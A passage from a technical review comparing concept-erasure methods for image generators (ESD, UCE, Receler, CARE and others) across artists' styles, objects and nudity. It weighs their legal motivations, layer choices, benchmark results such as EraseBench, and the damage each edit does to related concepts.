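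An independently created work does not infringe copyright, so a company accused of copying an illustrator could try to defend itself by training a second model without her pictures and showing that it still imitates her. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other people's copies and adaptations of her work may remain in the data. They are also wary of the reverse argument, in which the illustrator shows that the second model produces something different, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

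A request under privacy law may concern the training data itself, regardless of what the generator produces. If a woman complains that a company used photographs of her without consent, deleting them and retraining the model may be enough, even if the new model can still approximate her appearance. But the company must first decide which photographs to delete. It could remove only those that show her alone, or also family photographs, or even every street scene in which she appears in the background.

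Time is another constraint, since California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Gokaslan and colleagues cite an estimate of 200,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2. About 185 GPUs running day and night could retrain the model in 45 days, but thousands of people may make requests. Companies could handle requests in batches whenever they train a new version, but experts at a meeting of researchers and data protection regulators thought this impractical, partly because deleting a lot of data may make the model worse (Gray and Smith, *Technologist Roundtable*, 2025). Privacy law does not always require removal, though. In 2019 the EU's highest court accepted that Google could hide search results in EU countries without deleting the underlying information.

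The paper's discussion of safety is mostly about dangerous knowledge. School chemistry is harmless and deleting all of it would be absurd, but someone could use it to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Although the paper doesn't treat nudity as something to erase, the same reasoning applies. A generator may learn a woman's face from ordinary photographs and the human body from medical drawings and paintings, then combine them into a sexual image of her. That image would be non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), even though none of the training pictures was harmful. Where the training data itself contains NCII, Bogen and colleagues consider it suitable for removal because it is harmful in its own right.

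Suppression is awkward because a system has to recognise whatever it is supposed to block. A filter against Spiderman needs information about his appearance. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate pictures so that it could find and remove copies.

Bogen and colleagues conclude from these differences that researchers should "evaluate specific techniques against specific regimes". If a classifier no longer recognises Van Gogh in a generator's pictures, that is not evidence about copyright until somebody explains which of the original pictures were unlawful. Gray and Smith report similar advice from their meeting on language models. A method for preventing word-for-word copying needs a test for exact copies, and one for protecting privacy needs a test for facts about a person, even in new wording.

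### Reasonable effort and imperfect tools

The law may not demand perfection, and Bogen and colleagues don't think it should. They suggest that judges and regulators could expect a developer's best efforts to remove specific data and suppress related outputs, without seeking massive fines if something similar still gets through. They also accept that suppression is often what people care about. Under that standard, an ESD edit or a good filter might be all a developer needs.

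Concept erasure may work well enough to be useful, but that does little to show that the problems are one, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the harm. If a generator still draws a company's logo in 5% of attempts, the company may be satisfied. The same rate for sexual pictures of a real person would be alarming, since a user who tried twenty times would get one on average.

A related reply is that imperfect tools are still useful. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents erasure as a way to reduce misuse, warns that it doesn't guarantee complete removal, and recommends careful evaluation and human oversight. Bogen and colleagues would probably agree, since they describe unlearning as one tool among several, alongside licences and rules of use. They object to the belief that a developer can make a model that does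 "everything but X". Companies have also been cautious about relying on unlearning. At the July 2025 meeting, the experts agreed that most developers relied on filters and did not routinely use methods that remove information from the weights. At least one company, Black Forest Labs, now combines filters with fine-tuning against certain concepts.

### The middle view

The strongest reply is that each target does have its own standard but does not therefore need its own technique. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues defended this position for image classifiers in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), well before the dispute over generators. They argue that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on the application, yet they offer one algorithm, SCRUB, for three applications. Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou worked on both this paper and the one by Bogen and colleagues, so the two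 positions are evidently compatible.

SCRUB starts with a copy of the trained classifier. It alternates between training the copy's outputs to differ from the original's on the pictures to forget and training them to stay close to the original's on the rest. If the aim is to remove a bias or the effect of mislabelled pictures, the copy should make as many errors as possible on the forgotten pictures. If the aim is privacy, its error rate on those pictures should match that of a model that never trained on them, because an unusually high error rate reveals that a picture was once in the training set.

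For privacy, the researchers therefore add a step. They save a version of the copy after each round of training, then measure the final version's error on similar pictures never used in training. They then go back to the saved version whose error on the forgotten pictures is closest to that figure. The same algorithm thus stops at different points for different purposes. In their experiments, it was the most consistent method across all three purposes.

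Alkhatib and colleagues come close to a general version that would include generators. They, too, cite CommonCanvas against the gold standard of retraining, but conclude that developers should give statistical guarantees about outputs. In their definition, a grading function g scores each output, and the output passes (a = 1) if its score reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise a = 0. The edited model must satisfy two conditions:

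P_keep(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α

P_forget(a = 0) ≥ β

For an image generator, the grader g could measure how well a picture shows what the prompt requested. If α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, then on average at least 950 of 1,000 prompts for things worth keeping, such as other cartoon mice, should succeed, and at most 10 of 1,000 prompts for Mickey Mouse should. To remove nudity instead, the developer would replace the grader, both sets of prompts and probably both limits, but keep the same conditions.

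The definition has two gaps. It doesn't cover which data went into the model, and Alkhatib and colleagues concede that output guarantees alone may not satisfy data protection law. The guarantee also normally depends on real prompts resembling those in the test, and prompts from a user deliberately trying to get round the edit won't. The researchers point to statistical techniques that can partly correct for such a shift.

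Some work on image generators supports parts of the middle view. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) observes that how the ideal conditions for unlearning are put into practice "varies greatly across tasks" and can even be subjective. Nobody seems to have defended the view at length for styles, characters and nudity together, so for these targets it is mainly an interpretation of what researchers do. *ForceForget*, which was designed to remove nudity, is adapted to artists' styles by dropping the part of its training score that rewards safety. *GEM* (2026) finds that the trade-off between erasing a target and preserving everything else depends on the target. Formula-based edits preserve more for some narrow targets, while fine-tuning works better on broad unsafe concepts. *GEM* also proposes harder tests of what should survive. For example, after nudity is erased,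 a surfer on a beach should still wear a swimsuit and not an overcoat.

Evidence could show that the middle view is wrong in either of two ways. If techniques regularly failed when researchers moved them from one target to another, the problems would have few methods in common, and the separate-problems view would be closer to the truth. If success on one target reliably predicted success on the others, including success at preserving lawful content, separate tests would be unnecessary.

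### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

| Question | One-problem view | Separate-problems view | Middle view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one technique work on every target? | Yes, with some tuning | Success on one is no evidence about another | Often, but each target needs its own test |
| What else does the edit damage? | A general side effect that better methods will reduce | Damage that depends on the target's boundaries, which may be unclear | A common measure, with related concepts chosen for each target |
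| Which lawful uses suffer? | The same retention score covers them | They differ in kind, and some depend on facts outside the picture | Each specification must list the uses to protect |
| What does the law require? | It supplies a reason to make the edit | It sets a different task in each field | It sets the standard that a shared method must meet |
| Who decides what goes? | Whoever supplies the name of the target | Different people and institutions for each kind of target | Whoever has authority over that target's specification |

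## Whether one technique works for style, objects and nudity

Gandikota and colleagues were the first to erase styles, objects and nudity with one training rule, which pushes the model's noise predictions away from the target. But they applied the rule to different parts of the network. To erase a named artist's style, they changed only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and called this version ESD-x. To erase nudity or an object, they changed only the other layers, and called this version ESD-u.

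### Why the layers matter

A cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding c of each word by a matrix W to get the word's key or value. An edit adds a change ΔW to the matrix, so the word's contribution changes by ΔW c. Suppose that the edit responds to only one direction u, the direction of the embedding of "Van Gogh", and that it subtracts a fixed pattern v:

ΔW = −v uᵀ, and so ΔW c = −(u·c) v

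The edit's effect on any word is proportional to u·c, the overlap between that word's embedding and the embedding of "Van Gogh". If the overlap is 1 for the name, 0.5 for a close paraphrase and 0.05 for "beach", the edit has half its full effect on the paraphrase and hardly any on "beach". Real edits are more complicated, but the sketch explains why a cross-attention edit depends on the prompt's meaning and can affect more than the exact words erased. Using ESD-x, Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower and found that the tower's usual name also lost much of its effect.

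Editing the cross-attention layers suits an artist's name better than it suits nudity, because a model can produce nudity that nobody requested. One of the nudity prompts in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) describes the Greek god Apollo with short curly hair and a vibrant colour scheme. None of its words means anything like "nudity", so a cross-attention edit has little to act on. The other layers work on the half-finished picture itself. Self-attention layers, for instance, compare its regions with one another whatever the prompt contains, so changing them can affect bare skin as it takes shape.

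Each version of ESD does badly at the task the other is meant for. Two papers ran almost the same test, with 100 artists' styles to erase and 100 to keep. They scored the pictures with CLIP, a general model that measures how well an image matches a text. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD-x, and *Semantic Surgery* (2025) tested ESD-u. The scores for the unedited model come from Tian and colleagues.

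| Model | Match to the 100 erased artists | Match to the 100 kept artists |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.72 | 29.02 |
| ESD-x (cross-attention layers) | 20.89 | 28.90 |
| ESD-u (other layers) | 19.66 | 19.55 |

ESD-u erased the chosen artists slightly more thoroughly than ESD-x, but it also erased the other artists. For nudity, ESD-u worked better. When Gandikota and colleagues tested both versions on sexual prompts at the same strength (η = 3), their classifiers flagged 35% of the images from the unedited model, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u.

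The rule may not hold outside Stable Diffusion. *SACE* adapted ESD-x and ESD-u to Infinity, which builds a picture from coarse to fine. On the usual nudity benchmark, a detector found 282 sensitive body parts in the unedited model's images. ESD-u, the version designed for nudity, raised the count to 350, while ESD-x lowered it to 77 but also reduced image quality a great deal. The results for Van Gogh's style were closer to the older pattern, with ESD-u erasing more of the style than ESD-x but badly damaging unrelated pictures. A developer therefore can't choose which layers to edit from the type of target alone, though these results don't contradict the original experiments, because other researchers adapted the methods to a very different kind of model.

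The right layers also depend on what an artist wants removed. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) tried deleting the artist's name from each prompt, but Van Gogh's style still appeared when the prompt described his brushwork and colours. Their method works in the self-attention layers, which ESD-x doesn't change. To isolate the style, it compares the model's internal features for three prompts, such as a harbour by Van Gogh, an orchard by Van Gogh and the same harbour by another painter. It looks for features that the first two pictures share and that the harbour alone doesn't explain, then weakens them during generation, most strongly in the regions where they are strongest. In the published examples, this weakened the style whether or not the prompt named the artist.

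A cross-attention edit may be enough if an illustrator like Kelly McKernan objects only to people typing her name in prompts. If she objects to images that imitate her style, the erasure has to work even when the prompt doesn't name her, much as erasing nudity has to work on prompts that don't mention it.

### Four differences between the targets

Whether the prompt has to name the target is one of four properties that affect which technique will work.

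| Target | Where it appears | Does it need a name? | One look or many? | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An illustrator's style | Across the whole picture | Usually, though a description can be enough | One manner, applied to any subject | With difficulty, especially for little-known artists |
| A character or logo | In one region | Usually, though a description can be enough | A few fixed traits | Fairly easily |
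| An object such as a church | In one region, sometimes a large one | Usually | Many | Easily |
| Nudity | On exposed parts of the body | No | Many | Fairly easily, with false alarms |

Papers sometimes conflate whether a concept depends on the prompt with how much of the picture it occupies. Gandikota and colleagues call nudity "global" because it can appear whatever the prompt says. *SACE* calls nudity "local" because it occupies only part of the picture, and calls Van Gogh's style "global". Both descriptions of nudity are correct, but the first is a reason to edit layers that don't depend on the prompt, and the second is a reason to restrict the edit to a region.

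Ko, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mosaic*, built a method that relies on the target occupying a region. They train a small add-on to FLUX for each target. At every step of generation they run the original and edited models side by side, and measure the distance between their predictions v at each point of the picture:

D = ‖v_original − v_edited‖

The method uses the edited model's prediction where D is relatively large and the original model's prediction elsewhere. In a scene with Mario and a polar bear, the edit for Mario produces large values of D around Mario and the edit for the bear produces them around the bear, so the method can remove both and leave the background alone. In scenes with two target characters, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 29% for an adapted version of MACE. It also worked on celebrities. But Ko and colleagues state that it does not naturally extend to artistic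 styles. A style affects the whole picture, so the differences between the two models don't isolate a region to edit.

Tian and colleagues found a similar failure in Receler, which also uses a mask to choose the pixels to change. On the nudity benchmark, Receler left 160 detected body parts, compared with 315 for ESD-x. But on the 100 artists, it lowered the match to the erased styles only from 29.72 to 24.90, and the match to the kept styles fell almost as far, to 24.96. Tian and colleagues suggest that the mask is the reason. The number of targets doesn't seem to be the reason, because Receler successfully erased 50 celebrities at once.

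A style that covers the whole picture need not be spread more widely through the network, however. Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested this by taking an erased model and copying its 16 cross-attention layers, one at a time, into the original model. For each layer u, they calculated the share pᵤ of the total erasing effect that it produced alone. They then measured how evenly the layers contributed:

N = 1 / (16 Σ pᵤ²)

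N equals 1 if all 16 layers contribute equally and 1/16 if only one contributes. Zhang, Zhang and Liu averaged N over more than 70 targets of each type and got 0.702 for artists' styles, 0.635 for objects and 0.229 for celebrities. Multiplying by 16 gives the equivalent of about 11 equally important layers for a style, 10 for an object and fewer than 4 for a celebrity. They take this as evidence that styles don't suit ordinary erasure, but the gap between celebrities and the other two types is much wider than the gap between styles and objects. Part of that wider gap may come from the measuring tools, since they used a face detector for celebrities and CLIP for styles and objects.

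How much a target's appearance varies seems to matter at least as much. Before combining targets, Ko and colleagues erased ten characters and ten objects one at a time, with the same settings. The average success rate was 91% for characters and 58% for objects. Luigi disappeared from every image, while wolves disappeared from only 16% and foxes from 34%. This fits the idea that a character has a few fixed traits, whereas a wolf can look like many things, including a husky. But the categories overlap. The edit removed huskies from 82% of images and a backpack with the Louis Vuitton monogram from 88%, but Mickey Mouse from only 47%, which a test on Luigi would not have predicted.

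Churches illustrate the same difficulty. On Infinity, UCE reduced the share of images in Van Gogh's style from 64% to 18% and the share with nudity from 98% to 52%, but the share with a church only from 97% to 95%. The method in *SACE* reduced the first two further, to 8% and 17.5%, but it also did worst on churches. A church can be a cathedral or a wooden chapel, and most of its parts also appear in other buildings, so removing the crosses, as ESD tended to do, isn't enough to remove the church.

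One remedy is to define the target more broadly. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, have a language model write varied descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "ancient stone church". Each training step erases a random blend of these descriptions, with reference images as additional guidance. In a test on guns, a set of hostile prompts still produced guns in 38% of attempts without the blend and 2% with it. CeFlune and STEREO also mostly erased churches, among other objects, from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

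No target is the hardest for every method. *SharedSAE* (2026), which suppresses individual features inside Stable Diffusion's network, reports that styles are "substantially harder to erase" than objects because they combine colour, texture, lighting and composition. The features it found for nudity were concentrated on exposed parts of the body. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), by contrast, reports that its method worked best on styles. On Infinity, the church was the hardest to erase. These results make sense if each technique relies on some property of its target, such as a clear region or a distinctive name, and fails when that property is missing.

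### Why the scores don't share a scale

Researchers measure the removal of each target with a different tool, which makes it difficult to compare how hard the targets are to remove. *HOSE* (2026), for instance, uses the program NudeNet to count body parts and OWL-v2, a general object detector, to check whether objects are gone.

NudeNet detects a fixed set of body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. The user sets the minimum score for a detection to count, and Tian and colleagues chose 0.6. One image can contain several detections, so the number of body parts detected can exceed the number of nude images. Gandikota and colleagues checked some results by hand because NudeNet too often reported male genitals that weren't there. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* uses a language model that can interpret images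 as its main judge of nudity, and reports NudeNet's results only for comparison with earlier work.

*SACE* also asked 200 people to judge whether images contained nudity. They saw it in 52% of the images made after erasure with UCE and in 71% of those made after erasure with a newer method, VARE. But on the standard benchmark, NudeNet detected more sensitive body parts after UCE (233) than after VARE (126). A developer choosing between the two methods would therefore favor UCE based on the human judgments but VARE based on NudeNet, though the results may differ because the images came from different prompts.

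A common tool for detecting style is a classifier that recognises painters from a fixed list, so it works for Van Gogh but not for an illustrator who isn't on the list. Even for Van Gogh, it misses some images. It recognised him in only 64% of those that the unedited Infinity model made in his style, so an erasure that did nothing would appear to succeed 36% of the time.

CLIP can score images for any artist, object or character from a written description, even when no classifier exists for it. But its score has no natural zero, so it is hard to say how far it must drop before a style counts as removed. Zhang, Zhang and Liu compared eight methods on seven artists, using four measures of style. Their own method came first on two measures, both sensitive to texture and brushwork. ESD-x came first on the third and MACE on the fourth, CLIP. Since measures of the same target can disagree about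 the best method, comparing a style score with a nudity count is of little use.

The rules for borderline cases differ as well. Ko and colleagues use an image-reading language model, guided by three reference pictures of the target. They instruct it to count the target as absent if it is ambiguous or only partly visible. A half-erased Mickey Mouse therefore counts as a success, though Disney might still object to it. A strict nudity test would count a partly exposed body as a failure.

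Tests for nudity also tend to be broader than tests for style. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) erases "naked person" and also checks related phrases such as "nude woman" and "naked man". In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, the sample prompts for Van Gogh all contain his name, but the prompt about Apollo doesn't mention nudity. A method that works only on names could do well on that style test and fail the nudity test, even if the two targets were equally easy to erase.

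*SACE*'s 8% for Van Gogh came from a classifier and its 17.5% for nudity from human evaluation, and the unedited model started at 64% for style and 98% for nudity. These figures therefore don't show that style was the easier target. The result for churches is more informative, because none of the older methods had much effect on them, although several substantially affected the other two targets.

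### Filtering the training data

The evidence suggests that the effect of leaving unwanted images out of the training data also depends on the target, even though a developer can delete a painting as easily as a nude photograph.

Filtering reduces nudity but leaves a good deal of it. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced just over half as many flagged images as version 1.4. When Gandikota and colleagues checked by hand, the filtered model had reduced depictions of male genitals by 60%, while their edit had removed them completely. Version 2.1 used a less strict filter, and Tian and colleagues report 586 detected body parts for it, compared with 743 for version 1.4. The filter mainly reduced what it was meant to reduce, and the model still produced plenty of bare skin. Detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 177, but those of feet hardly changed and those of male breasts rose from 42 to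 57.

The CommonCanvas results for characters were mixed. A filter for a character has to find every image of a related costume or toy, whereas a filter for one illustrator's style could start from a list of her works.

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), including three of the researchers behind ESD, tested in *Opt-In Art* what happens to style if a developer removes almost all art from the training data. They started with a collection of photographs, deleted those whose captions mentioned art, and used CLIP to find and delete others that resembled art, which left about 9.1 million images. In a sample of 10,000, they found no paintings, but 71 images still contained some art, such as sculptures and logos. They estimated that more than 191 million of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, about a third, contained artwork.

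They then trained a generator from scratch on the photographs. Unlike CommonCanvas, it used a text encoder trained only on text, which may have included writing about Van Gogh but none of his pictures. The generator initially had little ability to imitate any artist's style.

The second half of the experiment is less encouraging for artists. Ren and colleagues chose 17 painters and gave the photograph-trained model between 9 and 50 paintings by each, 22 on average, and it learned to apply their styles to new subjects. Study participants saw three real works by a painter and chose which of two generated pictures better matched the style. They preferred this model to Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the painter's name, 76.2% of the time. Earlier exposure to art still helped somewhat. When Stable Diffusion used a more advanced technique for copying a style from an example, participants chose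 the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time.

The researchers also traced which training images most influenced particular results. The five most influential images for a picture in the style of Picasso were all paintings, but the top images for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein were ordinary photographs. Much of a model's ability to imitate a painter may therefore come from pictures that no artist could ask a developer to remove.

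Ren and colleagues conclude that a developer could build a generator that offers only the styles of artists who have agreed to take part. But they also conclude that if a few pictures are enough to teach a style, restricting the original training data may not protect artists who have refused. This is particularly troubling for a living illustrator, whose portfolio is probably online. The experiment didn't include characters or nudity, so it doesn't show that style is easier to relearn than other targets.

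### How much the targets can share

The objective behind ESD has remained useful for different kinds of concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues use it to erase nudity, Van Gogh, guns, tench and churches. Ko and colleagues use a version of it to train their edits for characters and objects, although the masks they add don't work for styles. Moving the model's predictions away from a concept makes sense for any concept the model can represent, so the one-problem view is still right about the objective.

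The same settings do not work for every target. The best layers depend on the target and the model, a mask helps with Mario but not with McKernan's style, and a church may need several descriptions, while Luigi needs only a name. *Erased but Recoverable* reports that erasures of every kind can weaken when somebody trains the model further. Published tests don't establish that erasure reliably lasts longer for any one kind of target.

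Software can choose some of the settings, which supports the one-problem view. CeFlune chooses layers automatically, and its success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a good reason to expect fewer separate tools in future. But it did much less well on Stable Diffusion XL, and only testing on that model revealed this. Infinity still drew churches 95% of the time after UCE was used to remove them, and a developer who tested UCE only on Van Gogh and assumed it would work equally well on churches would have missed the failure. On the technical question, the evidence favours the middle view that developers can share an objective and much of the code, but have to choose the settings and check the results for each target.

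## How much related content is lost with each target

Developers have to check both that the target is gone and what else the edit has damaged. When Amara and colleagues erased Claude Monet's style from Stable Diffusion, the model also became much worse at imitating his fellow Impressionist Camille Pissarro. Such losses are often larger for styles than for similar objects, at least with older methods. Researchers have hardly measured them for nudity.

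### Why erasing one concept damages others

The overlap between concepts is easiest to see in the "values" that a cross-attention layer computes for the words of the prompt. Some methods record the target's value as a list of numbers, t, and subtract that direction from the value v of each word during generation:

v_new = v − (t·v / t·t) t

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* points out that t contains more than what is unique to the target. Snoopy's value, for example, also includes what he shares with other cartoon characters. Suppose a value had only two numbers, one for "cartoon" and one for "Snoopy". Snoopy would be (1, 1) and Mickey Mouse, ignoring his own traits, would be (1, 0). For Mickey, t·v = 1 and t·t = 2, so the edit meant to remove Snoopy subtracts half of (1, 1) and leaves (0.5, −0.5), which halves Mickey's "cartoon" number.

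The paper's own method, CARE, corrects the direction. It records the values of M concepts worth keeping as the rows of a matrix B, and subtracts along

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where γ (gamma) controls the strength of the protection. If every kept concept is (1, 0) and γ = 0.5, the matrix in brackets has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, so d ≈ (0.67, 2). Mickey now becomes (0.9, −0.3) and loses only a tenth of his cartoon quality. Snoopy becomes (0.6, −0.2), which removes what was peculiar to him and keeps most of the rest. A larger γ brings d back towards t and weakens the protection.

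*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tested how erasing one concept affects 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. The researchers erased objects one at a time and generated 500 images of each of the 25. Most of the damage stayed within the erased object's own group. But images of oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) got worse whatever the researchers erased, including nudity and Van Gogh. The unedited model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60% of the time, so models seem to easily lose concepts they have barely learned. This could make it harder for developers to keep the styles of little-known illustrators, although the experiment measured damage only to objects.

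The overlap probably differs between targets, because an object's closest neighbours look like it, whereas a painter's colours and brushwork can appear on anything. Zhang, Zhang and Liu erased styles and objects, then compared images of 24 other concepts before and after each edit. Eight of the concepts were close to the target, eight were at a middle distance and eight were far away. If distance made no difference, each group would account for a third of the damage. When objects were erased, the close concepts accounted for 39.4% of the damage and the far ones for 29.4%. When styles were erased, the shares were almost even, at 34.5% and 32.5%.

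These are shares of the total, so they don't show that erasing a style does more damage overall. They do suggest that the damage is harder to predict, and that a developer who protects a short list of similar painters may miss much of it. The finding seems to conflict with *Fantastic Targets*, in which erasing Van Gogh barely affected most of the 25 objects, but that paper counted whether a classifier still recognised each object. Zhang, Zhang and Liu also measured changes in texture and general appearance, which can be large even when an object such as a church is still recognisable.

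Nudity overlaps with bodies, skin and clothing, which appear in many pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention them. The erasure method in *Fantastic Targets* searches for concepts that an edit is likely to disturb. For nudity it found "model", "drawing" and "toy", which is some evidence that these concepts are also close to it.

### What EraseBench measured

Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, a test covering more than 100 concepts, to measure how much removing a concept damages related ones. For objects, they showed a language model their lists of synonyms and similar animals for "cat" and asked it for similar lists for other targets. They also used the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For artists, they took names from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. People then checked whether existing generators could draw each concept well, and the researchers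 dropped the concepts that failed.

The results are averages over targets from four groups. Ten targets look similar to their neighbours, such as bees and wasps. Fifteen are artists, each with two similar artists as neighbours. Monet's are Pissarro and Alfred Sisley, and Gustav Klimt's are Egon Schiele and Alphonse Mucha. Eight targets belong to the same broader category as their neighbours, such as goldfish and guppies. The last 10 are each one half of a familiar pair, such as the sun and the moon.

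The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, Receler, MACE and AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn, the only one not mentioned earlier, trains the model with ESD's objective while searching for prompts that bring the target back. For each concept, the researchers wrote more than ten prompts with the help of a language model and generated ten images per prompt. They used CLIP to check whether each image showed the intended concept.

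The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the similar object or artist. Because the unedited model's score varies, the table also gives each score as a percentage of it. For ESD on artists, that is 40.3 / 69.0, or 58%.

| Model | Similar objects | Share retained | Similar artists | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 100% | 69.0 | 100% |
| ESD | 65.9 | 78% | 40.3 | 58% |
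| UCE | 82.7 | 97% | 61.0 | 88% |
| Receler | 65.4 | 77% | 22.8 | 33% |
| MACE | 66.4 | 78% | 49.2 | 71% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 76% | 27.4 | 40% |

Every method retained a smaller share of similar artists than of similar objects. The scores have margins of error of roughly three to six points, so the differences for UCE and MACE could easily be chance, but those for Receler and AdvUnlearn are far too large to be. Four of the five methods retained 76% to 78% of similar objects, but the same four ranged from 33% to 71% on artists, so you can hardly tell from the object scores which methods will damage other painters' styles.

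### Why Receler's score falls

EraseBench combines efficacy, generality and retention into one score, their harmonic mean. Efficacy and generality here are the percentages of images that still show the target and its synonyms, so the formula subtracts each from 100:

score = 3 / [1/(100 − efficacy) + 1/(100 − generality) + 1/retention]

For Receler on objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 8.1% of images and its synonyms in 20%, and retention was 65.4. This gives

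3 / (1/91.9 + 1/80 + 1/65.4) = 3 / (0.0109 + 0.0125 + 0.0153) = 77.58

On artists, the three inputs are 8.7%, 45.3% and 22.8:

3 / (1/91.3 + 1/54.7 + 1/22.8) = 3 / (0.0110 + 0.0183 + 0.0439) = 41.04

The first term hardly changes, because Receler removed artists' names about as well as it removed objects. The second rises somewhat, because describing an artist's style without the name still produced that style fairly often. The third almost triples, because Receler preserved similar artists less well than similar objects, and it accounts for about 83% of the increase in the sum. If Receler had preserved both equally well, it would have scored about 67 on artists.

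| Model | Objects: target left | Objects: synonyms left | Objects: combined score | Artists: target left | Artists: descriptions left | Artists: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 15.97 | 72.3 | 80.7 | 29.29 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 61.70 | 15.1 | 61.9 | 47.74 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 49.32 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 60.01 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 77.58 | 8.7 | 45.3 | 41.04 |
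| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 69.83 | 20.2 | 36.7 | 61.66 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 69.88 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 47.75 |

Receler has the best combined score on objects but the worst of the five methods on artists. UCE ranks last on objects and second on artists. Its high retention on objects is less impressive because it left the target recognisable in 41.8% of images.

The combined score rates artists slightly too low because it uses raw retention, without dividing by the unedited model's score. An edit that removed every target and synonym and did no damage would score about 94 on objects but 87 on artists. That seven-point difference is much too small to explain Receler's fall of more than 36 points.

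A more serious objection is that the artists may be closer to one another than the objects are. Receler's results for the goldfish group support this. Retention fell from 92.1 to 36.7, leaving 40% of the original score, which is almost as bad as its result for artists. AdvUnlearn fits the explanation less well, since it retained 65% in the goldfish group and 40% among artists. Closeness probably explains some of the difference between artists and objects, but the benchmark can't show how much.

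Recognition rates also understate the damage, because a distorted picture can still be recognisable. When the researchers used UCE to erase cats, an automatic scorer rated related pictures 72.4 for freedom from visible distortions, down from 87.7. MACE and AdvUnlearn did about as badly, even though they had lost more related concepts. Eleven people also compared pairs of images of concepts that should have survived, and they generally preferred the unedited model's quality to UCE's. Amara and colleagues didn't use the automatic scorer on artists because its makers had not trained it to judge style. Some individual losses were also much larger than the average. After UCE erased goats, CLIP recognised sheep in 37% of the images that should have shown them, down from 99%.

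### Nudity and other explicit content

EraseBench includes a smaller set of "explicit" concepts, a category it defines broadly enough to include kimonos and protests. The table lists each target, followed in brackets by the related concept that should survive, and gives the combined scores for the three methods tested on these concepts.

| Group | Targets and related concepts | Unedited | UCE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
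|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visually similar | Miniskirt (kilt), kimono (hanbok), tattoos (body paint), bare shoulders (strapless dress) | 16.4 | 63.2 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
| Same broader category | Nudity (Venus de Milo), bikini (gymnastic attire), gun (weapon), fight (boxing) | 23.5 | 62.6 | 58.3 | 56.3 |
| Familiar pairs | Christian cross (church), protest (riot), blood (veins), cigarette (lungs) | 19.6 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 74.9 |

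The paper reports only one average score for nudity, bikinis, guns and fights combined. A method could score well on this group by preserving boxing and weapons while losing the ability to generate the Venus de Milo. The scores also vary without an obvious pattern. UCE scored higher on the explicit concepts than on the goldfish group (62.6 against 51.1), while AdvUnlearn scored lower (58.3 against 71.9). With so few concepts, a single pairing can change the average a lot.

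The pairings are useful because they test for damage that a general test of picture quality would probably miss. An edit that removes bikinis, for example, should leave a gymnast in a leotard unchanged. But one marble statue is a small sample of the content that resembles nudity, and the set has no medical drawings, breastfeeding mothers or people at the beach.

The results for artists are more solid but also have limits. CLIP recognised only 69.0% of the similar artists before any erasure, so it measures style less reliably than objects. All the artists are famous and long dead, which makes them poor substitutes for a living, less famous artist such as Kelly McKernan. The researchers also deliberately chose similar artists who would be hard to separate from the target. Tian and colleagues tested 100 artists to keep who were not chosen as close matches, and the version of ESD that changes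 only the cross-attention layers did almost no damage to them. A developer who erases one illustrator's style can therefore expect the worst losses among artists with similar styles, and perhaps very few elsewhere if the edit changes only a small part of the model.

### Damage in longer prompts

Many of EraseBench's favourable results are for UCE, which kept 97% of similar objects. UCE did worse in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which tested six methods on more detailed prompts, with four images per prompt. The 5,056 prompts combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red wooden car". In images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP recognised the concepts meant to be kept 92% of the time. After erasure, the figure was 67% for UCE and between 53% and 58% for the other methods. Concepts closer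 to the target were lost more often. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

Erasure can also cause damage that a test of single concepts would miss. When a prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird, a model that can no longer draw benches may produce a wooden bird. According to CLIP classifications, the erased object's attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 61% after.

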